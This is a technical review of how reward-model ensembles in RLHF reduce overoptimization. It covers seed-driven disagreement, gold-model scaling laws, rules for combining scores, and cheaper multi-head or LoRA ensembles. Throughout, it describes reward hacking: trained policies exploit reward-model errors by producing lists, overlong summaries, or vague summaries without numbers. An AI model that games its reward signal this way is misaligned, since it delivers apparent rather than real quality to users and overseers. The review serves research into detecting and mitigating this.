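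The steady share has a simple interpretation. Suppose that two reward models' scores for responses to the same prompt follow a joint normal distribution with equal spread. The second model will then, on average, confirm a fraction $\rho$ of the first one's gain, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores. On this assumption, the correlation at the XL size on TL;DR is about 0.76 for models from different pretraining runs and 0.89 for models from the same run. The assumption can be checked, because it also implies that the two models prefer the same one of two responses with probability

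$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

This comes to 77% and 85%. The rates that Eisenstein and colleagues observed were 78% and 86%.

These correlations are between the models' scores, which reflect both the models' errors and whatever true quality the models detect. An ensemble's effective size depends on the correlations between the errors alone.

### How often two reward models choose differently

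The team also counted how often two reward models pick the same response out of $n$. For $n=16$, the table shows these rates beside the share of the picking model's score gain that also appears in other models' scores. This share is calculated from the published average scores. "Same run" and "other run" refer to pretraining runs.

| Task and size | Held-out accuracy (%) | Gain confirmed, same run | Gain confirmed, other run | Same choice, same run | Same choice, other run |
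|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 95% | 81% | 70% | 45% |
| TL;DR, large | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 93% | 75% | 65% | 39% |
| TL;DR, XL | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 89% | 76% | 57% | 40% |
| Helpfulness, base | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 93% | 79% | 62% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, large | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 58% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, XL | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 89% | 81% | 55% | 44% |

Two models choosing at random would agree about 6% of the time, so all these rates are far above chance. But reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time on both tasks and at every size. With 64 summaries to choose from, two XL models from different runs agreed only 26% of the time.

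These disagreements are often mild. When a second reward model would have picked a different response, its scores still show, on average, most of the improvement that the first model's scores show for the first model's pick. Many of the 16 responses are presumably about equally good, so a small difference in scores is enough to change which one is picked. The disagreements therefore matter less for average quality than the agreement rates suggest, but they still matter for predicting which response a system will give, because changing the seed usually changes the response.

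Agreement between reward models from the same pretraining run fell as the base model got larger on both tasks, while agreement between models from different runs showed no consistent trend. On the normal assumption, we can split the variance of a model's scores for one prompt into a part common to all the reward models, a part due to the pretraining run and a part due to fine-tuning. The fine-tuning part rises from about 5% at the base size to 11% at XL on TL;DR, and from 7% to 11% on Helpfulness. The pretraining part at XL is about 13% on TL;DR but only 8% on Helpfulness, so the fine-tuning seed had a slightly larger effect than the pretraining seed on Helpfulness. Size itself may not be responsible, because the team used one learning rate for all three sizes on these tasks, and it may have suited some sizes better than others.

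The agreement tables have no error bars, and the number of comparisons makes the results look more certain than they are. Each group of 25 models contains 250 pairs from different pretraining runs, but all 25 models come from only five runs. The best evidence that the difference is not due to chance is that models from different runs agree less than models from the same run in every row of the table, and that each size has its own five pretraining runs.

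### Disagreement during reinforcement learning

The responses so far came from a policy that had not yet been optimized against a reward model. To see what happens once optimization begins, Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on TL;DR by reinforcement learning and, every 2,000 steps, sampled five summaries for each validation prompt. For pairs of reward models, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two models' rankings of the five summaries. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated.

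The correlation fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. It was substantially lower for reward models from different pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the policy becomes highly tuned to the reward model that trained it, and that the preference data don't determine how reward models should judge the responses the policy now writes.

Part of the decline may also come from the summaries becoming more alike, which often happens during reinforcement learning, particularly when the KL penalty is weak. Similar summaries are harder to rank consistently than different ones, so the correlation could fall even if the reward models were as reliable on the new summaries as on the old. The gap between same-run and different-run pairs is safer evidence, since both groups rank the same summaries. It shows that pretraining seeds still matter after optimization,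 but not how much of the decline over time comes from unfamiliar responses.

### Ten heads on one frozen model

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) measured disagreement among ten reward models based on Google's Gemma-2B-IT, a more recent model than T5. Like most current chat models, Gemma has only a decoder, whereas T5 reads its input with a separate encoder. The researchers describe the ten reward models as independently trained on the same data, but they have nearly everything in common.

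The team first fine-tuned all of Gemma with one reward head, a final scoring layer of 2,048 weights. They then attached nine more heads, froze the rest of the network and trained all ten heads for half an epoch on the same examples in the same order. The nine new heads differed from one another only in their starting values, while the original head had already been through the first stage of training. Changing only the starting values of a head is a much smaller change than using a new fine-tuning seed in the nested design, which also changes the order of the examples and lets the whole network adapt.

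Much of the variation between the heads may be left over from their random starting values. When the representation is frozen, the Bradley-Terry loss is a convex function of a head's weights, so it has no separate local minima. With enough training, all ten heads would give the same score differences on the training pairs. But the training was short. The optimizer was a version of Adam, which typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. In 2,060 steps at a rate of at most 0.00001, a weight would move by about 0.02 at most, which is roughly the size of the starting values that common default methods give the weights in a layer of this width.

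Banerjee and colleagues scored responses from RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. Its four categories are Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. For every preferred response, they calculated the variance of the ten scores. The median variance was above 3 in all four categories, and some variances were above 10. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) appears to describe the same measurement and reports medians from 3.81 on Chat to 5.14 on Safety. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, which seems large because a 2-point lead is large under the Bradley-Terry model.

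### Offsets, scales and rankings

But some or all of this variance could come from the constant $C(x)$, which has no effect on any choice. Banerjee and colleagues recognize this, and they also calculated the variance of the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, where a constant offset cancels out. This variance was also substantial, so the heads differ by more than offsets. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the heads have learned different preferences.

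That conclusion doesn't follow from the variance, because the heads could also differ in scale. Suppose that they all start from one common score $s(x,y)$ and that head $j$ stretches it by a positive factor $a_j$:

$$r_j(x,y)=a_j\,s(x,y)+C_j(x)$$

The difference between two responses is then

$$r_j(x,y^+)-r_j(x,y^-)=a_j\big[s(x,y^+)-s(x,y^-)\big]$$

The differences no longer depend on the offset, but they still depend on $a_j$. If the ten heads score the preferred response higher by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points, the variance of the differences is 9.2, even though all ten rank the two responses the same way. If five heads score it higher by 0.1 and five score it lower by 0.1, the variance is only 0.01, even though the heads are evenly split on which response ranks higher.

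A difference in scale doesn't affect best-of-n, which only picks the highest-scoring response, but it does affect reinforcement learning, where doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the weight $\lambda$ on the KL penalty. Two heads that rank all responses identically could therefore produce policies that move quite different distances from their starting point. A developer could correct this by rescaling the scores or adjusting $\lambda$, but neither would fix a difference in ranking.

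One way to measure disagreement about ranking is to count how many of the ten heads put the preferred response first. Without that count, one needs the preferred response's average lead as well as the variance, because the same variance can occur with different amounts of disagreement. If the leads are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 2% of heads will reverse the order when the average lead is 4 points, and 31% when it is 1 point.

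*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* describes relative preferences as much more consistent on Reasoning than in the other categories, although the raw scores varied about as much. Most of the raw variance on Reasoning must therefore be an offset common to both responses. But the ten heads may still agree no better than in other categories about which response is right. A correct program and a faulty one can differ by a few characters, so every head may give them almost the same score, and a very small difference between heads could then reverse the programs' ranking.

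Standardizing each reward model's scores over a whole data set doesn't solve this. Afrin and Shihab point out that a model can have the right average over all prompts and still score one prompt's responses too high and another's too low, and these offsets add to the measured disagreement. They cite a related finding by Landesberg, who studied a single judge choosing among four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's overall correlation with the labels made it look much better at choosing among responses to the same prompt than it was, because the correlation came mostly from differences between prompts.

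The measures in the nested design largely avoid these problems, because a model's choice of a favourite and its ranking of five summaries don't change if its scores all rise by a constant or all double. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore provide direct evidence that reward models trained from different seeds rank responses differently. The evidence from the ten Gemma heads is compatible with that but much weaker.

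### Larger models and recent benchmarks

The nested experiment used small models that were already dated in 2023, and its results might not carry over to current decoder-only models. A brief search found no repetition of the experiment on such models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each reward model on about 22,000 examples, half of the Helpfulness data. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on collections of 270,000 and 80,000 comparisons, separately and combined. More data should reduce the seed's effect, at least for responses like those in the data. However, the 14-fold increase in model size from T5-base to T5-XL did not generally improve agreement.

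Current reward models also go through more training stages than the T5 ones. Developers often build them on a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, and sometimes preference training, and each stage has its own seed. Malik and colleagues found that the choice of stage matters. They built reward models on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and on versions of Tulu 3 8B, all of which descend from the same pretrained Llama model. After training on both collections, the best one built on Llama Instruct scored 72.8 on the benchmark, compared with 68.2 to 68.7 for those built on Tulu. Sharing a pretraining run evidently doesn't make two reward models equivalent, but this comparison changes the whole post-training recipe, so it can't isolate the effect of a seed.

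Recent benchmarks could in principle show how much scores vary between seeds. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, but their breakdown by base model and training data gives only the best score across hyperparameters and seeds, which doesn't show the spread and tends to rise with the number of runs. The three versions of Tulu differ by half a point, no more than the standard deviation between seeds in most of the T5 groups. That standard deviation comes from a different test, so the comparison is rough, but a gap this small could easily be due to chance. The four-point gap between Llama Instruct and Tulu is harder to explain by chance.

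One result in *RewardBench 2* suggests that differences between reward models may matter less than one would expect. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. When the reward model's base and training prompts matched those of the policy, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. The experiment could still miss effects of a seed, because the team measured average performance on nine standard tasks and reported the best checkpoint over a variety of settings for each reward model. Reporting the best checkpoint can hide a policy's deterioration later in training, and an average over standard tasks is weak evidence of how a policy handles unusual requests.

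*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary language models trained from independent seeds with models that branch off late from a common parent. The branches' predictions differ less because of their shared training. Adding a reward for disagreement more than doubled the spread of their predictions at the strongest setting reported, but it also made the individual models worse at predicting text. That loss offset between 93% and 106% of the added spread, so the ensemble gained almost nothing. In the T5 experiment, by contrast, new pretraining seeds increased disagreement between reward models that remained about equally accurate.

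Repeating the pretraining half of the T5 experiment at today's scale would be very expensive. A developer could repeat the fine-tuning half for much less by training five reward models with different seeds on one current base model and counting how often they choose different responses. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 pretrained T5 models, so others can study the effect of the pretraining seed at that smaller scale without repeating the pretraining.

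## Trials of reward-model ensembles

Reward models trained with different seeds often rank the same responses differently, so when one overrates a response, the others may not. Combining several reward models should therefore make reward hacking harder. To test this, researchers optimize a policy against an ensemble and then measure the quality of the policy's responses. They can't use the ensemble's score for this, because it includes any errors the policy has learned to exploit.

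### A gold model in place of human raters

Tracking true quality throughout optimization takes a very large number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, which is right by definition in this artificial setting.

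The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's gold score is set to zero, these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it, and both differ between the two methods. The best-of-n score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d=\alpha/\beta$. The team chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

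The fall tells us something about the errors of reward models. If a proxy's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy score would add, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

points of true quality, where $e$ is the noise. This is less than one point but never negative, so true quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that real errors either have a different distribution or arise in some other way, for example because the proxy fails on extreme responses.

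They also found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not give a higher gold score at the same divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. If the penalty only works like early stopping, a better reward has to come from another method, possibly an ensemble.

Researchers still use gold models. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label the data for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

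### Rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a gold model to test ensembles. They compared three rules for combining the scores of $J$ reward models. Mean optimization uses the average,

$$\bar r(x,y)=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}r_j(x,y)$$

Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, $\min_j r_j(x,y)$. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple $w$ of the variance across members from the average:

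$$\bar r(x,y)-\frac{w}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(r_j(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Suppose that five reward models score three responses as follows, and that $w=0.5$.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3.0 | −1 | 1.0 |

One member scores B far too high, which puts B above A under the mean. The other two rules put A first, even above C, which four of the five members score much higher. Under these conservative rules, a single member cannot promote a bad response, but it can block a good one.

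### Results against the gold model

The policy in this study was a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The gold model had 7 billion, and most of the proxies had 44 million. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies from one pretrained model on the same data, changing only the fine-tuning seed, so this was a finetune ensemble. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels at random to imitate disagreement between human raters.

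With best-of-n, all three rules improved the final gold score over the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never fell with either conservative rule, but it did fall with the mean when labels were noisy. The result with clean labels is weaker than it looks, because the team could generate at most 12,500 responses per prompt, which made over-optimization hard to observe without added noise, even with single proxies.

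Percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret because they depend on where zero lies, and the win rates are more modest. With noisy labels and 12,500 responses, the uncertainty-weighted ensemble's choice beat a single proxy's choice on 58.2% of prompts, where 50% would mean no difference. The mean had a win rate of 57.8%, although it was the only rule under which the gold score had started to fall. With larger proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, the win rates rose to 73.8% for the uncertainty-weighted ensemble and 72.3% for the mean.

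The rule for combining proxies mattered more in reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the uncertainty-weighted ensemble beat single proxies on 63.1% of prompts, while the mean ensemble beat them on 56.2%. With the smallest proxies, of 7 million parameters, these win rates were 59.0% and 50.8%, so the mean was barely better than a single proxy.

Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with weight 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance, and the gold score stayed stable when one experiment ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. With a single proxy reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which constrained the policy enough to lower its final score.

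This is probably because the policy trained on the mean moved towards responses on which the proxies disagreed. During that training, the variance between members grew by a factor of 2.5 with noisy labels and almost 3 with clean ones. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, it grew by only about 20%. An ensemble of four did about as well as one of five, and both did noticeably better than an ensemble of three.

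The five single proxies also differed in robustness. Their validation losses were similar, and the small differences did not predict which proxies were robust. With clean labels, the proxy with the highest loss showed no over-optimization under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. A lucky seed may therefore do as well as an ensemble, but it cannot be identified from its validation loss. This is a practical reason to use ensembles even if their average benefit is moderate.

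The study by Coste and colleagues doesn't show how much performance would vary between one ensemble and another made of five new proxies. The standard deviations they report come from comparing an ensemble with each of its five members and, in reinforcement learning, from training the policy with three seeds.

A high score from the gold model also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. Asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, a policy trained on a single proxy produced a long answer that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The policy trained on the uncertainty-weighted ensemble wrote a more varied answer, but it placed Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south. A 1.4-billion-parameter model may lack the knowledge to answer correctly, but the gold score can reflect such errors only if the gold model detects them.

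### An ensemble trial on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data, using the T5 reward models from their experiment with 25 models per task and size. They built pretrain ensembles from five pretraining runs and finetune ensembles from five fine-tuning seeds on a single pretraining run. They combined the models' scores using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus one standard deviation.

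The team had no gold model to define true quality, so they used other evaluators. One was T5-XXL, a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. It was 79.5% accurate on held-out TL;DR comparisons, against 71.4% for the XL models. It may still share some of their errors, so the team also used PaLM-2-Large, a language model that had not seen the preference data. They showed it two responses in both orders, sampled eight verdicts for each order and took the majority.

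The table shows best-of-n results when the ensemble's scores are averaged. Each figure is the share of prompts on which T5-XXL scored the selected response higher than a response from the starting policy. Best-of-n used 64 candidates per prompt for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness.

| Task and size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
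| TL;DR, large | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, XL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, base | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, large | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, XL | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Pretrain ensembles did best in every row and single models did worst. At the XL size on TL;DR, the pretrain ensemble failed to beat the starting policy on 10.0% of prompts, compared with 14.7% for the single model. The finetune ensemble, whose members differ only in their fine-tuning seed, achieved less than half of this improvement.

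Using a larger reward model is an alternative to ensembling. A pretrain ensemble of five large models, with 3.9 billion parameters in total, did about as well on TL;DR as one XL model with 3 billion (85.0% against 85.3%) and slightly better on Helpfulness. A developer who has a bigger base model may gain as much by using it as by training an ensemble of smaller ones, and can still combine the two.

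PaLM-2 also rated single XL models significantly below ensembles on both tasks. It rated pretrain ensembles significantly above finetune ensembles on TL;DR, but the difference on Helpfulness was not significant. Every pretrain ensemble of a given size used the same five pretraining runs, so a small p-value can't show that five other runs would have done equally well.

The combining rules performed similarly here, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Conservative rules had more of an advantage in the gold-model study, perhaps because of differences in the reward models and their training data. On TL;DR, conservative rules did slightly better with the smaller reward models, which Eisenstein and colleagues take as a sign that high variance is a bigger problem for smaller models. The proxies in the gold-model study were mostly smaller still, and the advantage was clearest when they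 were trained on noisy labels.

### Reinforcement learning and the second evaluator

In reinforcement learning, the team trained a separate policy for each weight $\lambda$ on the KL penalty and ran each for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence. Weakening the penalty lets the policy reach a higher score under its reward model. If the T5-XXL score falls at the same time, the policy has probably begun to hack the reward model. The table shows how the average T5-XXL score changed when the team weakened the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 on TL;DR and from 0.05 to 0.025 on Helpfulness. The ensembles again used the mean of their members' scores.

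| Task and size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| TL;DR, large | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| TL;DR, XL | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |
| Helpfulness, base | 1.03 → −0.35 | 1.50 → 0.04 | 1.75 → 1.22 |
| Helpfulness, large | 1.83 → 1.51 | 2.09 → 2.20 | 2.10 → 2.29 |
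| Helpfulness, XL | 2.02 → 2.32 | 2.15 → 2.48 | 2.20 → 2.55 |

The score fell in four of the six rows for single models, three for finetune ensembles and two for pretrain ensembles, both with the smallest reward models. At the XL size, the two kinds of ensemble had similar scores, and the finetune ensemble was slightly ahead in one TL;DR setting. A fair comparison must also account for how far each policy moved, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that pretrain ensembles consistently offered the best trade-off between the T5-XXL score and KL divergence.

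XL ensembles look safe when T5-XXL is the evaluator, but less so when PaLM-2 is. In PaLM-2's comparisons of policies trained with XL reward models, there were more cases in which the win rate fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Pretrain ensembles still did at least as well as the alternatives, and at a lower divergence. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models can overestimate performance. This would happen if T5-XXL shared errors with the ensemble, because it would then give high scores to some of the responses that exploit those errors. However, PaLM-2 has its own errors, and the trial included no human ratings of the final policies.

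On the third task, XSum/NLI, ensembles brought only small improvements, and varying the pretraining seed made little difference. The team conjectures that every reward model led the policy to the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries, which contain fewer statements that could be wrong.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

In studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles generally beat single reward models, but some over-optimization remained under reinforcement learning with little or no KL penalty. The two groups' conclusions differ more than their results. Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles can effectively counter over-optimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. The studies also differ in several other ways, and neither tests these differences one at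 a time, so we can only judge which are likely to matter.

The results probably depend on where the labels come from. Randomly flipping a quarter of the labels makes each reward model less precise, but the response with the higher gold score is still labelled as better 75% of the time, so with enough data the ranking is the same as with clean labels. Much of the remaining error varies with the seed, because each model fits the noise differently, and averaging is good at removing such error. Human raters also make systematic mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove because every member of the ensemble learns them. These mistakes can't show up as errors in the gold-model study, because any bias in the gold model counts as true quality.

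The ensemble design can't explain why the first study was more optimistic, because that study varied only the fine-tuning seed, which was the weaker design in the second study.

The amount of training may explain part of the difference. Coste and colleagues measured gold score and KL divergence at points along a training run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy in the middle of a run may not yet have found the highest reward available at its current divergence, and so may not have found the worst hacks, so they trained to near convergence at each penalty weight. The 10,000-step experiment in the gold-model study partly addresses this concern, but it covered only one proxy size and one penalty weight.

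The studies also differ in their criteria for failure. In the gold-model study, failure mainly meant a fall in the gold score. Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the policies' outputs, which provided the strongest evidence against ensembles.

### Hacks that every member rewards

The team found five ways in which the policies' outputs had drifted far from both the starting policy and the preference data. They then tracked each during training with a large-size pretrain ensemble and with each of its members alone.

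About 8% of the answers in the Helpfulness preference data were lists, with similar shares among preferred and rejected answers. After training with the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers were lists. Three of the five members led to a similar share when used alone.

On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the original post. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were a little longer than the rejected ones and copied a little more, but the trained policy's summaries were much longer than either.

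On XSum/NLI, the summaries became shorter and less specific, and the share of outputs containing numbers dropped quickly for every member of the ensemble. A summary that leaves out how many people an accident injured can't get the number wrong, so a reward model that checks only for consistency doesn't penalize the omission.

The evaluator's score did not reveal the first two of these problems. The T5-XXL score for the large pretrain ensemble was still rising at a penalty weight of 0.01, where the team measured summary length, and in the setting where they measured lists. Either T5-XXL also favoured lists and long summaries, or other improvements raised the score by more than these lowered it. Either way, someone had to read the outputs to notice the change.

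These hacks show that the seed doesn't always decide what the data leave open. Several reward models from different pretraining runs pushed the policy the same way on lists, although the preference data give no evident reason to favour them. Reward models can agree on a feature that the data leave open if the architecture, the pretraining text and the preference data all push them the same way. Retraining with a new seed won't change that shared preference, and the members of an ensemble will share it too.

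Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to the way neural networks extrapolate. Earlier work found that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a model is undecided between two answers, but underestimate it on inputs far from the training data. Optimization can move a policy's responses far from that data, where all the reward models make the same mistake.

A simple example shows why conservative rules don't necessarily help. Suppose that each reward model has learned, from summaries of similar length, to add a fixed number of points per extra word. Across members this number averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A summary with $L$ extra words then gains $0.10L$ points on average, and the members' scores have a standard deviation of $0.02L$. The mean minus one standard deviation is

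$$0.10L-0.02L=0.08L$$

which still grows without limit. The minimum also keeps growing as long as every member's number is positive. Subtracting half the variance gives

$$0.10L-0.5\,(0.02L)^2=0.10L-0.0002L^2$$

which peaks at 250 extra words. This rule does eventually stop the policy, but perhaps only after the summaries have become many times too long. The members' disagreement grows with distance from the data, but their shared enthusiasm grows as well, and at first it grows faster than the penalty.

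### Disagreement as a warning sign

The conservative rules rely on the assumption that reward models disagree more where they are wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already tested this assumption and found only weak support for it. They fine-tuned ensembles on the TL;DR comparisons, starting from small versions of the language model Gopher. The members of each ensemble shared a pretrained model but had different starting values in the final layer. Each member also trained on its own random half of the data, with double weight on each example.

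To measure error exactly, the researchers trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They used this "oracle" to label the data for the ensembles. For each comparison, they calculated the variance of the members' predicted probabilities and the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. If disagreement reliably indicated error, the comparisons with the highest variance would also have the largest KL divergence.

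The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 for ensembles of 3 and reached 0.36 for an ensemble of 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. Training each member on different data didn't make a significant difference. The ensembles' probabilities were well calibrated overall, so the problem was specifically in separating uncertainty in the model from randomness in human choices.

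In a separate experiment, Gleave and Irving used disagreement between reward models to decide which comparisons people should label. At each step, each method picked one of 16 randomly drawn comparisons, up to a total of 4,096. None of the methods improved the reward model's accuracy significantly faster than choosing at random. Afrin and Shihab tried a similar idea, training policies on the prompts where reward models disagreed most. In three paired runs with different seeds, this improved the score by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 compared with random prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the average improvement runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so three runs were too few to show whether the method helps.

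Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensembles failed because all the members came from one pretrained model and were too similar. They had no pretrain ensembles to test this. The later T5 trial partly supports their explanation. New pretraining seeds made ensembles more effective, but they were not enough to eliminate the common hacks.

The conservative rules can still be useful during optimization, when they penalize disagreement, even though disagreement correlates only weakly with error in general. Gleave and Irving measured that correlation across ordinary comparisons, whereas optimization favours the responses with the highest scores. These are more likely than most to score highly because of one member's large error, which is the kind of error that disagreement detects. Averaging also helps, and it needs no estimate of uncertainty.

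### Reward models from several families

If members with different pretraining seeds are still too similar, a developer could combine reward models that differ in architecture, training data and maker. Afrin and Shihab audited such a group of five publicly available reward models, of which three used DeBERTa, one Gemma and one Mistral. They measured quality with a sixth reward model, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which they kept out of the ensembles. Two small language models wrote 32 responses to each of 200 test prompts, and the ensemble selected one.

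Four reward models from all three families had an effective size of only about 1.5, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.55 between their errors. At that correlation, the effective size would stay below 2 no matter how many similar models were added. The true effective size may be somewhat larger, because errors in the Llama model's scores count here as shared error.

The ensemble reduced overrating more than it improved quality. With the smaller of the two language models, replacing one DeBERTa reward model with the group of four cut the overrating of the selected response by a third, from 1.19 to 0.80. The loss of quality relative to the best available response fell by only a tenth, from 1.80 to 1.62. The results for the other language model were similar. An ensemble may therefore make the reported score more accurate without choosing much better responses. These comparisons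 are only descriptive, because the researchers could not compare results prompt by prompt from the surviving records.

The audit can't show whether mixing model families is better than combining models from one family. Both two-member groups contained only DeBERTa models, so the only mixed group was also the largest. Afrin and Shihab therefore withdrew an earlier finding on this question.

They then ran a better-controlled test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, which let them check quality exactly. They tested every possible group of the five reward models on the same responses. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensemble of all five selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overrated its selections less.

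No combining rule was reliably better than the plain mean. On 120 test problems with 32 candidate answers each, the mean selected a correct answer 12 times. The minimum, the uncertainty penalty and a rule that weights members by the covariance of their errors each did so 13 times. The single reward model that had looked best on separate calibration problems did so 9 times. A perfect selector would have done so 44 times, so even the best rules missed 31 problems that had a correct candidate. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so these results are weak evidence about which rule is best.

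Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so the result depends on the evaluator. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral, as judges of the same responses. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly towards opposite rankings. The estimated loss of quality from using an ensemble of DeBERTa models was 4.0 with one judge and 7.3 with the other.

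Afrin and Shihab derived a guaranteed limit on how much an ensemble overrates the responses it selects. Calculating it requires pairs of responses to the same prompt that two outside measures have scored. They had 80 pairs from GSM8K, and in all 855 combinations of group, rule and number of candidates, the limit was no lower than the largest error possible on the scoring scale. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

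## Cheaper ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

An ensemble of separately trained reward models takes a lot of compute and memory, because every member scores every response during reinforcement learning and has to stay in memory beside the policy. Banerjee and colleagues' Gemma-2B reward model takes up 9.34 GB on disk, so ten separate copies would need more than 90 GB, while ten heads on one network need hardly more than a single model. Training the full model took 51 hours on four GPUs, and training the ten heads afterwards took 7. Since 2024 researchers have proposed several ways to reduce these requirements. Most let the members share weights, which also tends to make their errors more alike.

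### Sharing most of the network

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of building an ensemble of $k$ members. In the table, $m$ is the number of parameters in the main network, $h$ is the number in a scoring head and $a$ is the number in a LoRA adapter.

| Design | Parameters | What differs between members |
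|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | $k(m+h)$ | All weights, after training with different seeds |
| Several heads | $m+kh$ | The heads |
| LoRA adapters | $m+kh+ka$ | The heads and the adapters |

In the multi-head design, every head reads the same features $\phi(x,y)$. If head $j$ has weights $\theta_j$, two heads disagree about a response by

$$(\theta_i-\theta_j)^{\top}\phi(x,y)$$

If the network represents a correct answer and a subtly wrong one by almost the same numbers, every head will give the two answers almost the same score, and adding heads won't help.

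Disagreement between heads that share a network can also mislead, because briefly trained heads, like the ten Gemma heads, may differ mainly in their random starting values. When each of these values has variance $s^2$, the variance of the heads' scores is about $s^2\lVert\phi(x,y)\rVert^2$. This variance depends on the size of the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, not on how well the preference data cover the response.

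Zhang and colleagues used ensembles of three members based on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting responses with those of a GPT-3 baseline. They ran the best-of-n experiments ten times and reinforcement learning five times, and the ensembles consistently had higher win rates than a single reward model. With best-of-n, adapters did as well as separate models. In reinforcement learning the adapters did best, but the team couldn't compare them with a full ensemble because it couldn't load several separate models at once.

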